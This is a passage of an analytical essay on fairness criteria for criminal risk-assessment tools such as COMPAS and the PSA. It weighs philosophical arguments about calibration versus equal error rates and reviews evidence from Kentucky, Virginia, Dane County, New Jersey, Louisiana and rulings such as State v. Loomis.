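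## Whether choosing a criterion presupposes a political view

Safety, deterrence and desert point towards different fairness criteria, or towards none. Critics of risk scores often conclude that nobody can choose a fairness criterion on technical grounds alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The idea of fairness does not by itself select one criterion.
2. Only an aim of the justice system, or an idea of equality, can justify a criterion.
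3. People disagree politically about those aims and ideas.
4. Anyone who chooses a criterion therefore takes a political side.

"Political" here includes any dispute about how the state should use its power to jail people and who should bear the harm from its mistakes, whether or not the dispute involves party politics. Such disputes can still have better and worse answers. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) argue that the impossibility theorem shows there are no easy answers but does not make every answer equally good.

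### One maxim, two criteria

Many people would say fairness means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to this maxim. Suppose Carl and Dan both receive a risk score of 7, and Eve receives a 3. Carl reoffends, but Dan and Eve do not. A supporter of calibration would compare Dan with Carl, who had the same estimated risk, while a supporter of equal error rates would compare him with Eve, who had the same outcome. As Green and Hu argue, people who agree on the maxim still have to decide which features make two people alike.

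(The encyclopedia links equal error rates with giving the same score to people who are equally likely to reoffend. That is closer to calibration. Error rates compare people by outcome, and people with the same outcome may have had very different risks.)

Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue in *This Thing Called Fairness* that part of the COMPAS debate arose because people didn't make clear how they were assessing fairness, a word that lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists use differently. Clearer language would have helped, but Northpointe and ProPublica could each have defined fairness precisely and still disagreed about which definition should guide a court.

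Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, looks for the missing reasons in theories of how to distribute goods and burdens. He invents a tool for parole decisions, with these results:

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 280 | 50 |
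| Base rate | 48% | 70% |
| Share classed as high risk | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 7% | 36% |

If designers are responsible mainly for what they intend, they should answer for the labels they assign. That supports predictive parity, which this tool satisfies, and makes unequal error rates a side effect. If designers owe most to the people a tool harms, they should equalise false positive rates whenever a label leads to punishment, which this tool does not do. A libertarian, as Leben understands the view, would let a tool pass on existing inequalities but not increase them. Someone who thinks people should be treated as they deserve would compare only people who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their prior convictions.

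These pairings support the premise that a criterion needs a reason from outside statistics, but political views and criteria match only loosely. Leben applies the libertarian limit to both kinds of error, and describes it both as a gap and as a ratio. The tool fails on false negatives either way, since those rates differ by 29 percentage points and the base rates by only 22. On false positives, the tool passes if the limit is a gap, because the rates differ by 7 points, less than the base rates do. But it fails if the limit is a ratio, because the Black false positive rate is 1.7 times the white one, while the Black base rate is 1.4 times the white one. Libertarian principles do not determine which version to use. Many libertarians would also object to treating a group's rate of reoffending as its contribution to a common enterprise, as Leben does.

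### Beliefs about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace disagreements about fairness to beliefs about the world. They distinguish between the traits a decision-maker would ideally know and the measurements that are available. A parole board might want to know a prisoner's propensity to commit crime and attitude to risk, but have only family history and age to use instead.

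Nobody can observe people's traits directly, so a designer has to assume something about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two worldviews that supply such an assumption. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect the traits accurately. Under "we're all equal", every group has similar traits, and unequal measurements come from how society treats and records people. Friedler and colleagues show that a designer can guarantee similar treatment for similar people only by assuming that the data are accurate, whereas methods that remove discrimination between groups assume that the groups are equal.

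Friedler and colleagues do not assign the first worldview to Northpointe and the second to ProPublica, and Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, reach a result nearly opposite to that pairing. They object to disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in a tool's labels is larger than the gap in the trait it is meant to predict. If the groups are truly equal in that trait, any gap in the labels is too large, so the tool must label the same share of each group high risk. If the data are accurate, equal error rates are enough to prevent amplification.

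A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate and q the share of the group classed as high risk. Then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR is the true positive rate. If both error rates are the same in groups a and b, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q_a − q_b = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

The last bracket is never more than one, so the gap in labels cannot exceed the gap in base rates. Now suppose instead that each label is equally reliable in both groups, so that a share v of high-risk people and a share w of low-risk people reoffend. Then p = qv + (1 − q)w, which gives

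q_a − q_b = (p_a − p_b) / (v − w).

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 percent. A tool with a true positive rate of 65 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent in both groups would label 47.5 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other high risk, a gap of 3.5 points. If instead 60 percent of the people labeled high risk and 30 percent of those labeled low risk reoffend in both groups, the tool would label 67 and 33 percent high risk. That gap is about 33 points, because the 10-point difference in base rates is divided by 0.3, the difference between the two reoffense rates. Yeom and Tschantz conclude that predictive parity puts no limit on how much a tool can amplify a difference in base rates. So a person who fully trusts the arrest data can have a reason to prefer ProPublica's criterion to Northpointe's.

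COMPAS fails their test under either worldview. In ProPublica's counts, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. That gap of 24 points is twice the gap in base rates, and Barenstein's correction barely changes the ratio. But a supporter of a single threshold would not accept the test. In the county with accurate scores of 20 and 60 percent, the court treats everyone with the same risk alike, yet it detains 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. That is a gap of 30 points, while their base rates differ by only 12. The claim that a gap in labels should never exceed a gap in base rates is itself an idea about equality.

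The worldviews are also less political than they look, because part of the disagreement is about facts. Better records could help to show whether arrests exaggerate Black offending, and the answer seems to differ between drug crime and assault. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is true in practice and define a range of views between the two, according to how biased the data are.

Even so, a question of value remains. Friedler and colleagues ask at what point in life a college should measure an applicant's intelligence, and a similar question arises for crime. Two groups may have the same prospects of a law-abiding life as infants but offend at different rates by age 25 because of unequal schools and jobs. A judge who knew all of this would still have to decide whether to respond to the adult's risk or to the equal prospects the groups had as infants.

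### Formal and substantive equality

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) connects calibration with formal equality, which means applying the same rule to everyone regardless of their group's circumstances. He connects equal error rates with substantive equality, which means judging a rule by whether it reduces or deepens existing disadvantage. On this reading, the impossibility theorem proves that applying the same rule to everyone in an unequal society must produce unequal results.

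Green illustrates the difference with McCleskey v. Kemp, a 1987 Supreme Court case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, presented statistics showing that the state disproportionately imposed the death penalty on Black defendants whose victims were white. The Court upheld the sentence because he had not shown that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. A court concerned with substantive equality would have had to take the pattern more seriously.

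Green pairs fairness criteria with kinds of equality, but one of his own examples is a problem for that pairing. He imagines a tool that predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Because it makes no errors, it is calibrated and its error rates are equal. It still labels more Black than white defendants high risk if past oppression has left Black people with a higher rate of offending. A court that jailed everyone with that label would punish them for conditions they did not choose. If that is a failure of substantive equality, then equal error rates do not guarantee substantive equality.

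Two years later, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) classified both criteria as formal, because both apply to a single decision and leave out what comes before and after it. This classification is better, but it weakens the argument that choosing between them is political. If both criteria are formal, a county choosing between them is not choosing between formal and substantive equality.

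A perfect tool would also serve egalitarian aims better than Green allows. If it predicted rearrest, it would flag 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants in ProPublica's data, which is half the gap COMPAS produced. No one who wasn't rearrested would get a high score. Better prediction could therefore reduce the racial gap in detention, even though it would not address the causes of crime.

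### Relating as equals

Zhang draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees equality as a relationship between people rather than a pattern of distribution. In her view, people are equal when they can deal with one another as moral equals and take full part in a democracy. They need the capabilities to live as human beings, which require food, shelter and health care; to contribute to the economy, which require education and a choice of work; and to act as citizens, which require votes and social standing.

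Zhang argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that people jailed before trial face assault and illness, lose jobs, plead guilty sooner, and often cannot vote in practice although they keep the legal right. Where a neighbourhood already has many people in jail, the harm spreads to children, churches and the networks people use to find work. Zhang thinks that a tool with a false positive rate of 20 percent for both races would therefore still do more harm to Black communities, because its mistakes would add to a heavier existing burden.

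Her remedy is to lower Black defendants' risk scores slightly, which she would do even if the arrest data were unbiased. If a court could foresee every crime, she would still have it release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor offences. She accepts the extra crime as long as it does not become so serious that it damages people's capabilities in turn. She cites figures from Washington, D.C., where only 1 percent of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial.

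That figure is only partly reassuring, because it covers everyone the courts released, and Zhang's adjustment would add defendants whom the tool rates as riskier. Her rule also doesn't fully match her reason for it, since the reason concerns neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates but the rule adjusts scores by race. A Black defendant from a suburb where few people go to jail would get a lower score, while a white defendant from a heavily jailed neighbourhood would not. Zhang accepts that the details should vary by city and that other communities may have the same claim. A rule based on the harm each detention would do might follow her reasoning more closely and might avoid some of the legal obstacles to race-specific scores.

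Long's case for a higher threshold for Black defendants is based on individual interests, not democratic standing. Two different ideas of equality can therefore support much the same rule.

Lazar and Stone take the history of disadvantage just as seriously but demand less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for everyone else. In their view, people who adopt such a model reinforce the injustice that made it inaccurate. Their reasons depend on what has happened to a group, so Hedden's example of randomly filled rooms does not count against their view. But at ProPublica's threshold, COMPAS classified 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants correctly. On this measure, the complaint against the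 tool is small, and whether it holds at all depends on how easily Northpointe could have closed the gap.

### Whether a prediction can be fair apart from its use

Defenders of calibration can argue that fairness does select a criterion. Hedden does not mention the purpose of punishment in his argument from evidence, and he treats the fairness of a prediction as separate from the justice of what a court does with it. This position has some merit because calibration, unlike the complaint about error rates, does not depend on whether a high score leads to jail or to help. A prosecutor, a public defender and a social worker would all have reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone.

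Hedden's claim is controversial, but the controversy is not obviously political. Lippert-Rasmussen relies on intuitions about hiring when he doubts that miscalibration is unfair. He and Hedden could disagree about the concept of fairness and still agree about how the state should use its power, voting for the same party and favouring the same criminal sentences.

This defence, however, covers only part of what designers decide. They also choose what the score predicts (any new arrest, for example, or only violence), which groups to check for calibration, and what counts as high risk. Green notes that in some tools the highest category corresponds to a rearrest rate of just 3.8 percent. Such a label could be perfectly calibrated and still lead a judge to jail 100 people when only about 4 of them would have been rearrested.

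A score can also be hard to separate from its use in practice. Green cites two experiments in which risk scores higher than people's own estimates swayed them more when the defendant was Black. Green and Hu raise a broader worry about sentencing, which is supposed to balance incapacitation, deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment. A risk score gives judges a number for incapacitation, the predicted chance of reoffending, but none for the other goals, so judges may give incapacitation more weight. Sentencing policy would then change without a vote or a public debate. Green and Hu offer no evidence that this has happened, but a court could check by comparing sentences before and after judges start to see scores.

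Some defects are mistakes on any view of what courts are for. In 2016 a New York prisoner was denied parole after a coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary problems, although the prisoner had not broken a rule in ten years. Other tools overestimate the risk of missed hearings because their designers used data from before courts began sending text-message reminders. Even someone who wants more detention has no reason to want either mistake, since both lead to detaining the wrong people. Officials can correct such errors without settling a political argument, but they would still have to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

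### Agreement without shared aims

It is hard to deny that people disagree politically about aims, but the conclusion critics draw from this may not follow. People often support the same policy for different reasons. Green himself describes how risk tools gained support from Democrats and Republicans, prosecutors and defence organisations. In 2017 Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, proposed a bill to replace money bail with risk assessment, so that release would depend on risk instead of wealth. Some supporters of such a bill might want fewer people in jail, while others might want to make sure that those who pose the most risk are held.

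People with different aims could likewise favor the same fairness criterion. A voter who cares only about safety and a voter who cares about wrongful detention can both want calibrated scores. Each relies on an aim, as the argument claims, but a county that adopts calibration has not sided with one against the other.

Green warns that the phrase "criminal justice reform" can cover very different changes, and supporters who agree on a tool may still disagree about where to set its threshold. Someone who wants fewer people in jail will set it higher than someone who worries about crime. Politics seems hardest to avoid here, because choosing a threshold means trading off needless detentions against crimes.

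Surveys could test whether ordinary people's preferences among fairness criteria follow their politics. A useful survey would avoid terms such as "calibration" and describe two tools by their results. With one tool, 60 percent of the people flagged in each group might reoffend. With the other, 30 percent of the people in each group who do not reoffend might be flagged. Researchers would ask each person to choose a tool, and separately ask about party, race and the purposes of punishment. If conservatives and progressives chose alike, the link between criteria and party politics would look weak. If their choices changed when a flag led to counselling instead of jail, that would suggest they were judging the consequences of being flagged more than the score itself.

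Judges' views are relevant too, since they act on the scores. *Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that a strong majority of the judges surveyed agreed that courts should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing eligible offenders, an aim that many retributivists reject. But the same judges differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment itself and in how they used the state's tool.

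### The decision as the problem

A more radical criticism is that choosing between criteria distracts from the injustice of the decision itself. Green argues that the conflict between criteria is troubling only when past and present oppression has made a trait that officials treat as a warning sign more common in one group, and officials respond to that trait with punishment. He proposes changing both conditions.

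In what Green calls the relational response, governments could reduce the difference in risk before anyone reaches a courtroom by improving schools, welfare and housing, and by repealing laws that turned minority groups' behaviour into crime. In the structural response, courts could detain fewer people at every level of risk, offer help instead of jail, and limit the damage that detention does to people's jobs and trials. Algorithms would have a supporting role, for example in clearing old criminal records. Green also cites *Interventions over Predictions*, by Barabas and colleagues, for the idea of using algorithms to direct support to people at high risk.

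Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The relational response would be a real escape, because equal base rates remove the conflict. The structural response leaves the conflict in place but makes the consequences of a high score less severe. If a high COMPAS score meant 3 days in jail instead of 30, the error rates would not change. But among defendants with no new arrest, the average extra time that Black defendants spent in jail compared with white defendants would fall from 6.4 days to about 15 hours. This would benefit defendants of both races without any adjustment to the score.

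Green still thinks fairness metrics suit decisions in which the data do not reflect a social hierarchy and the consequences do not deepen one, though few decisions in a US criminal court would qualify. His recent book, *Algorithmic Realism*, extends the approach to data science in general. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he recalls helping to build a model for the city of Memphis to identify properties that needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions, and the website he and his colleagues had built soon stopped working. He now judges an algorithm mainly by what happens when people use it. On its page for the book, Penguin Random House promises a "renewed, but realistic, optimism" about data science, which is quite different from saying that courts should give up on algorithms.

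Green's case against risk scores in particular rests on an openly political standard. In the 2020 paper, he judges reforms by whether they lead towards a society without prisons. Under that standard, a fairer risk score can do harm by making detention look legitimate. People who think some defendants should be in jail will not accept the standard, so this part of the case cannot persuade them. It is also uncertain whether fairness metrics make detention look legitimate. ProPublica used error rates to attack COMPAS, and Green cites that work as an example of how statistics can help the case for structural reform.

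Green wants fewer decisions to depend on anyone's prediction, including a judge's. Judges predict too, so dropping a tool does not remove the conflict between criteria. Most of the Virginia judges endorsed weighing risk, so the aim Green criticises did not originate with the algorithm. These points are an effective objection to removing the tool and changing nothing else, but not to Green's proposal.

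A harder problem for Green is that a judge at a bail hearing has to release, supervise or detain someone today, while better schools may not affect the crime rate for years. Some of his proposals are quicker, because a county could stop detaining people for minor charges almost at once. But courts also need somewhere to send people. In Virginia, 58 percent of the eligible offenders whom the state's tool rated low risk received no alternative sentence, and a strong majority of the judges surveyed said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. (Slobogin says that 42 percent were imprisoned, but he may have reversed the figures.) Where alternatives are scarce, money for treatment places might do more for low-risk defendants than any change to the fairness of the score.

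Suppose a county quickly releases the 700 of its 1,000 defendants who face minor charges. A judge still has to estimate how dangerous each of the other 300 is and decide how much danger justifies detention. If base rates differ between the groups among those 300, the choice between calibration and equal error rates remains, and it affects the defendants who have the most to lose from a mistake.

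## What happened when courts and legislatures changed the rules

In June 2011 Kentucky changed how judges were supposed to use a risk score but kept the same formula for calculating it. The state is therefore a good starting point for asking whether outcomes depend more on a score's statistical properties or on the rules for using it.

### Kentucky: a new recommendation for an old score

According to *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), Kentucky's formula at the time scored defendants on 12 yes-or-no questions, for a maximum of 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, a past felony conviction 1, and not having a settled local address 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the exact score. Just before the law changed, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges allowed release without money bail in only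 32 percent of them. The new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with that among a control group of high-risk defendants. By this comparison, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50 percent. Part of that increase may have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Albright's 2025 revision adjusts for the remaining cases and puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off.

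Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges political cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point to the legislature. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not include judges' reasons.

The recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at the same risk level had been about equally likely to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid it, because more of them were high risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the difference in response arose because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. An audit of the score could not have found this problem,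 because judges were making different decisions for Black and white defendants with identical scores.

The abstract of the 2025 revision doesn't mention race, so this result deserves somewhat less weight than the main one. Albright's comparison also assumes that bail decisions for the two risk groups would have moved in parallel without the law. It measures money bail rather than detention, and some people can pay bail and avoid detention.

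The effect on detention was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of defendants released rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Stevenson's original study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), covered more than a million cases and found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose along with releases. It found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for different regional trends. This is compatible with Albright's result, which also comes mainly from differences between places. That explanation may matter little to a Black defendant who has to find bail money because of the county he lives in.

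### Virginia: judges with other aims

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The scores for nonviolent offenders were meant to send low-risk people to alternatives instead of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the low-risk cut-off, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, though they often departed from it.

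Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Sentences got shorter for low-risk people and longer for high-risk people, and total incarceration stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges hold more of the people who would have reoffended.

Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend and so get high scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied. Their leniency looks like a prediction error if the aim is to prevent crime, but it makes sense if a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. In the published version of their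 paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to offend, which would have cancelled out any benefit. For people near the cut-off, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This is evidence against Castro and colleagues' view, taken from Roodman's review, that longer sentences for high-risk people achieve nothing. One can still object that such people may not deserve longer sentences.

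Racial gaps in sentencing did not change detectably across the state, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But the gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score.

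Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, the reverse of what officials had planned. The guidelines allowed judges to give longer sentences to high-risk sex offenders and did not recommend shorter ones for anyone. Sentences may have fallen because a low score protected judges from blame for leniency, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky.

### Mecklenburg County: changes before anyone saw the score

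Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2014. The tool, developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a scale of 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses nine facts about age and criminal history and does not require an interview. Each county decides which release conditions go with which scores.

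Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, evaluated the change for the research organisation MDRC. They used the trend from January 2012 to May 2014 to predict what would have happened without it, and compared the prediction with the actual results for people arrested in December 2014:

| | Predicted | Observed |
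|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 51% | 40% |
| Booked into jail after arrest | 73% | 63% |
| Convicted | 33% | 29% |
| Missed a court date | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| New charge before the case ended | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| New violent felony charge before the case ended | 2.4% | 2.9% |

The county booked fewer people into jail, and new charges were only slightly above the prediction. That small excess may reflect riskier defendants, since felonies made up a growing share of arrests. But the drop in detention mostly spared people a day or two in jail, and the shares of people held for more than 10 or 30 days barely changed.

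The score itself probably had little to do with these changes. A magistrate decides whether to release a person soon after arrest, before the PSA report exists. Detention at this stage fell to 57 percent, compared with a predicted 73 percent. The county had also trained its staff and encouraged them to release people without money bail, which may explain why magistrates changed their decisions without seeing any scores.

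Redcross and colleagues looked for a separate effect of the report in domestic violence cases, which go straight to a judge who has the report because magistrates cannot decide them. The judges set money bail in 51 percent of these cases, close to the predicted 54 percent. But domestic violence cases are unusual, and the judges had been getting scores from an older tool since 2011, so the study cannot show what happens when a county first introduces scores. It also cannot separate the effects of the PSA from those of the training and other policies that came with it.

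In their supplementary report, Redcross and colleagues found that the PSA rated 18.6 percent of Black defendants and 9.1 percent of white defendants as high risk. Black and white defendants at the same risk level were about equally likely to get money bail before and after the change. Low-risk Black defendants were still 1.2 times as likely as low-risk white defendants to spend time in jail after arrest, possibly because of the charges they faced.

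The policy change reduced money bail slightly more for white defendants than for Black defendants, even though the two groups were treated equally at each risk level. Combining the bail rates at each level with each group's mix of risk levels gives a drop from about 51 to 42 percent for white defendants and from about 52 to 44 percent for Black defendants. The gap grew by roughly a point because the largest reduction was for low-risk people, who made up half of white defendants and a third of Black defendants. A county that ties bail more closely to risk should expect unequal effects like these wherever the groups' risk levels differ.

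### Dane County: a randomised trial

Researchers at Harvard's A2J Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis, describes it as the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Chance determined whether the judge at a first hearing received the PSA scores and a recommendation. The judge then either released the person on a signature or required cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report interim results:

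| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often but did not require cash bail noticeably more or less often.

It is harder to tell whether the judges' decisions improved. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation gets around this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released. If judges release 500 of those who would stay out of trouble in one half and 520 in the other, the second half has 20 fewer false positives, whatever the unknown number is. Researchers can count false negatives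 directly among the people released, so they can calculate the difference in total errors without knowing the total in either half.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judges made, particularly by requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it.

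That last result partly reflects the county's rules. The PSA recommended cash bail in over a third of cases because Dane County officials had decided which scores should lead to it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false positives. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the recommendations as Dane County set them than against the scores' ability to rank people by risk.

In their 2023 paper on the trial, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little effect on existing racial differences in the judges' decisions. They found some signs that it made decisions harsher for high-risk men and more lenient for women.

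The trial is the strongest study here of a deployed tool, but it covers only one county and one kind of decision. Cash bail differs from detention, since some people pay it and others stay in jail for unrelated reasons. Judges may also behave differently when they see scores in only some of their cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how assigning cases to judges in different ways could change a trial's estimates.

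### New Jersey and Illinois: changing the decision itself

New Jersey adopted the same tool as Mecklenburg County, the PSA, but made much larger changes to its pretrial rules. From January 2017, the state almost stopped using money bail. Prosecutors who want to detain someone must ask for a hearing and show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would be enough. The law also sets deadlines for bringing detained people to trial. Judges see a PSA score but cannot jail anyone on the basis of the score alone.

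The state judiciary counted 8,899 people in jail awaiting trial at the end of 2015 and 4,995 at the end of 2018, a drop of 44 percent. The number had already fallen to 7,173 when the law took effect, perhaps because courts and police were preparing for it or because of unrelated trends.

The judiciary also compared people charged in 2014 with people charged in 2017. The share accused of a new serious crime before their case ended rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent, and the rate of court appearances fell from 92.7 to 89.4 percent. These changes are small given how many more people were free before trial, but comparing two years cannot show how much the law contributed to them. Jahn and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, compared New Jersey with a weighted combination of other states and found no detectable increase in firearm violence after the reform.

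Black people were 54 percent of the jail population in both 2012 and 2018, although about 3,000 fewer of them were in jail in 2018. Someone who cares about the number of Black people in jail would call this a great success, but someone who compares the groups' shares would see no progress.

An opinion article in The Hill compared New Jersey, where detention fell dramatically, with Lucas County, Ohio, where detention rose after officials adopted the same risk assessment, the PSA. The two places differed in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but the properties of a shared tool cannot easily explain opposite results.

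Illinois ended cash bail on September 18, 2023, two months after the state's Supreme Court upheld the law. Everyone is presumed eligible for release, and prosecutors can seek detention only for certain charges or when someone is likely to flee. The law does not require counties to use risk scores, and courts that consult one may not deny release based on the score alone.

Researchers at Loyola University Chicago reported that one year into the reform, jail populations had fallen by about 14 percent in Cook County and other urban counties and by about 25 percent in rural ones. Courts issued warrants for missed hearings in about 15 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent before, which is evidence against the prediction that ending cash bail would greatly increase missed hearings. Reported crime also fell, but it was falling in much of the country, so the decline in Illinois does not prove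 that the law made anyone safer. Statewide totals also do not measure changes in racial gaps.

Both reforms have political opponents. In August 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to identify places that had substantially ended cash bail and to identify federal funds that the government could withhold from them.

### Louisiana: a score with binding force

Judges in the places described so far could disagree with the score, but in Louisiana the score now prevents many prisoners from seeking parole, and the parole board cannot overrule it. In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year. Prisoners with older convictions can still apply, but only if a tool called TIGER rates them as low risk rather than moderate or high.

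In an April 2025 report on the law, ProPublica and the local news organisation Verite News described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who was preparing for a parole hearing when he learned that TIGER rated him as a moderate risk. The tool relies on factors such as work history and age at first arrest, and does not count prisoners' efforts to improve themselves in prison. Officials originally wanted it to help them choose rehabilitation programmes. ProPublica found no other state that used risk scores to automatically rule out parole for so many prisoners.

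Under the Louisiana law, every false positive denies a prisoner a parole hearing. An advisory score can mislead a parole board, but the board can also notice that a prisoner is blind and 70. In Louisiana nobody can correct a mistaken score, because the board never sees the case. A moderate score keeps a prisoner inside, while a prisoner with a low score gets a hearing at which the board can still refuse parole.

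The COMPAS figures illustrate the possible effect of such a cut-off, although they come from a different tool and population. Louisiana's line between low and moderate risk corresponds to the threshold ProPublica used in Broward County. If Broward had denied a hearing to everyone above that line, then among defendants with no new arrest, it would have excluded almost twice as large a share of Black defendants as of white defendants. To learn whether TIGER produces a similar gap, researchers would need its scores, each prisoner's race and records of what prisoners did after release. For prisoners the law now excludes, those records will not exist until they finish their sentences.

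Better calibration would not address Alexander's complaint either. Even with a calibrated score, someone has to decide how much risk should disqualify a prisoner from a hearing, and in Louisiana the legislature made that decision for every case at once.

### Legal limits on how courts may use a score

Wisconsin's highest court took the opposite approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without the owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not examine the secret formula, and because the scores described groups rather than him and took his sex into account.

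The court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may still consider the score when deciding, for example, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Each report must also include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

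It is hard to tell whether these restrictions work. A judge who has seen a high score can give other reasons for a long sentence and sincerely believe them. The warning also mentions possible racial bias but includes no guidance on how to account for it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate Black defendants could discount their scores, even though Flores and colleagues found the scores roughly calibrated by race. The warning is of little help unless the judge knows which fairness criterion the critics used.

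Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The Act's recitals give examples of the characteristics involved, including nationality, place of birth, number of children and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

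Because of the word "solely", the Act still allows many of the tools in this debate. It classes a system as high-risk if police or other law enforcement authorities use it to assess the risk of reoffending and the assessment does not rely only on profiling. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, might be high-risk if it counts as an AI system, which is less clear for a simple scoring formula. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

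*Loomis* and the AI Act mainly regulate how much a decision may depend on a score and what else must support it. Neither requires calibration or equal error rates. US law on race-specific thresholds adds a limit on how a court may satisfy a fairness criterion, but it does not require a particular one.

### The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal and the remaining case for the tools

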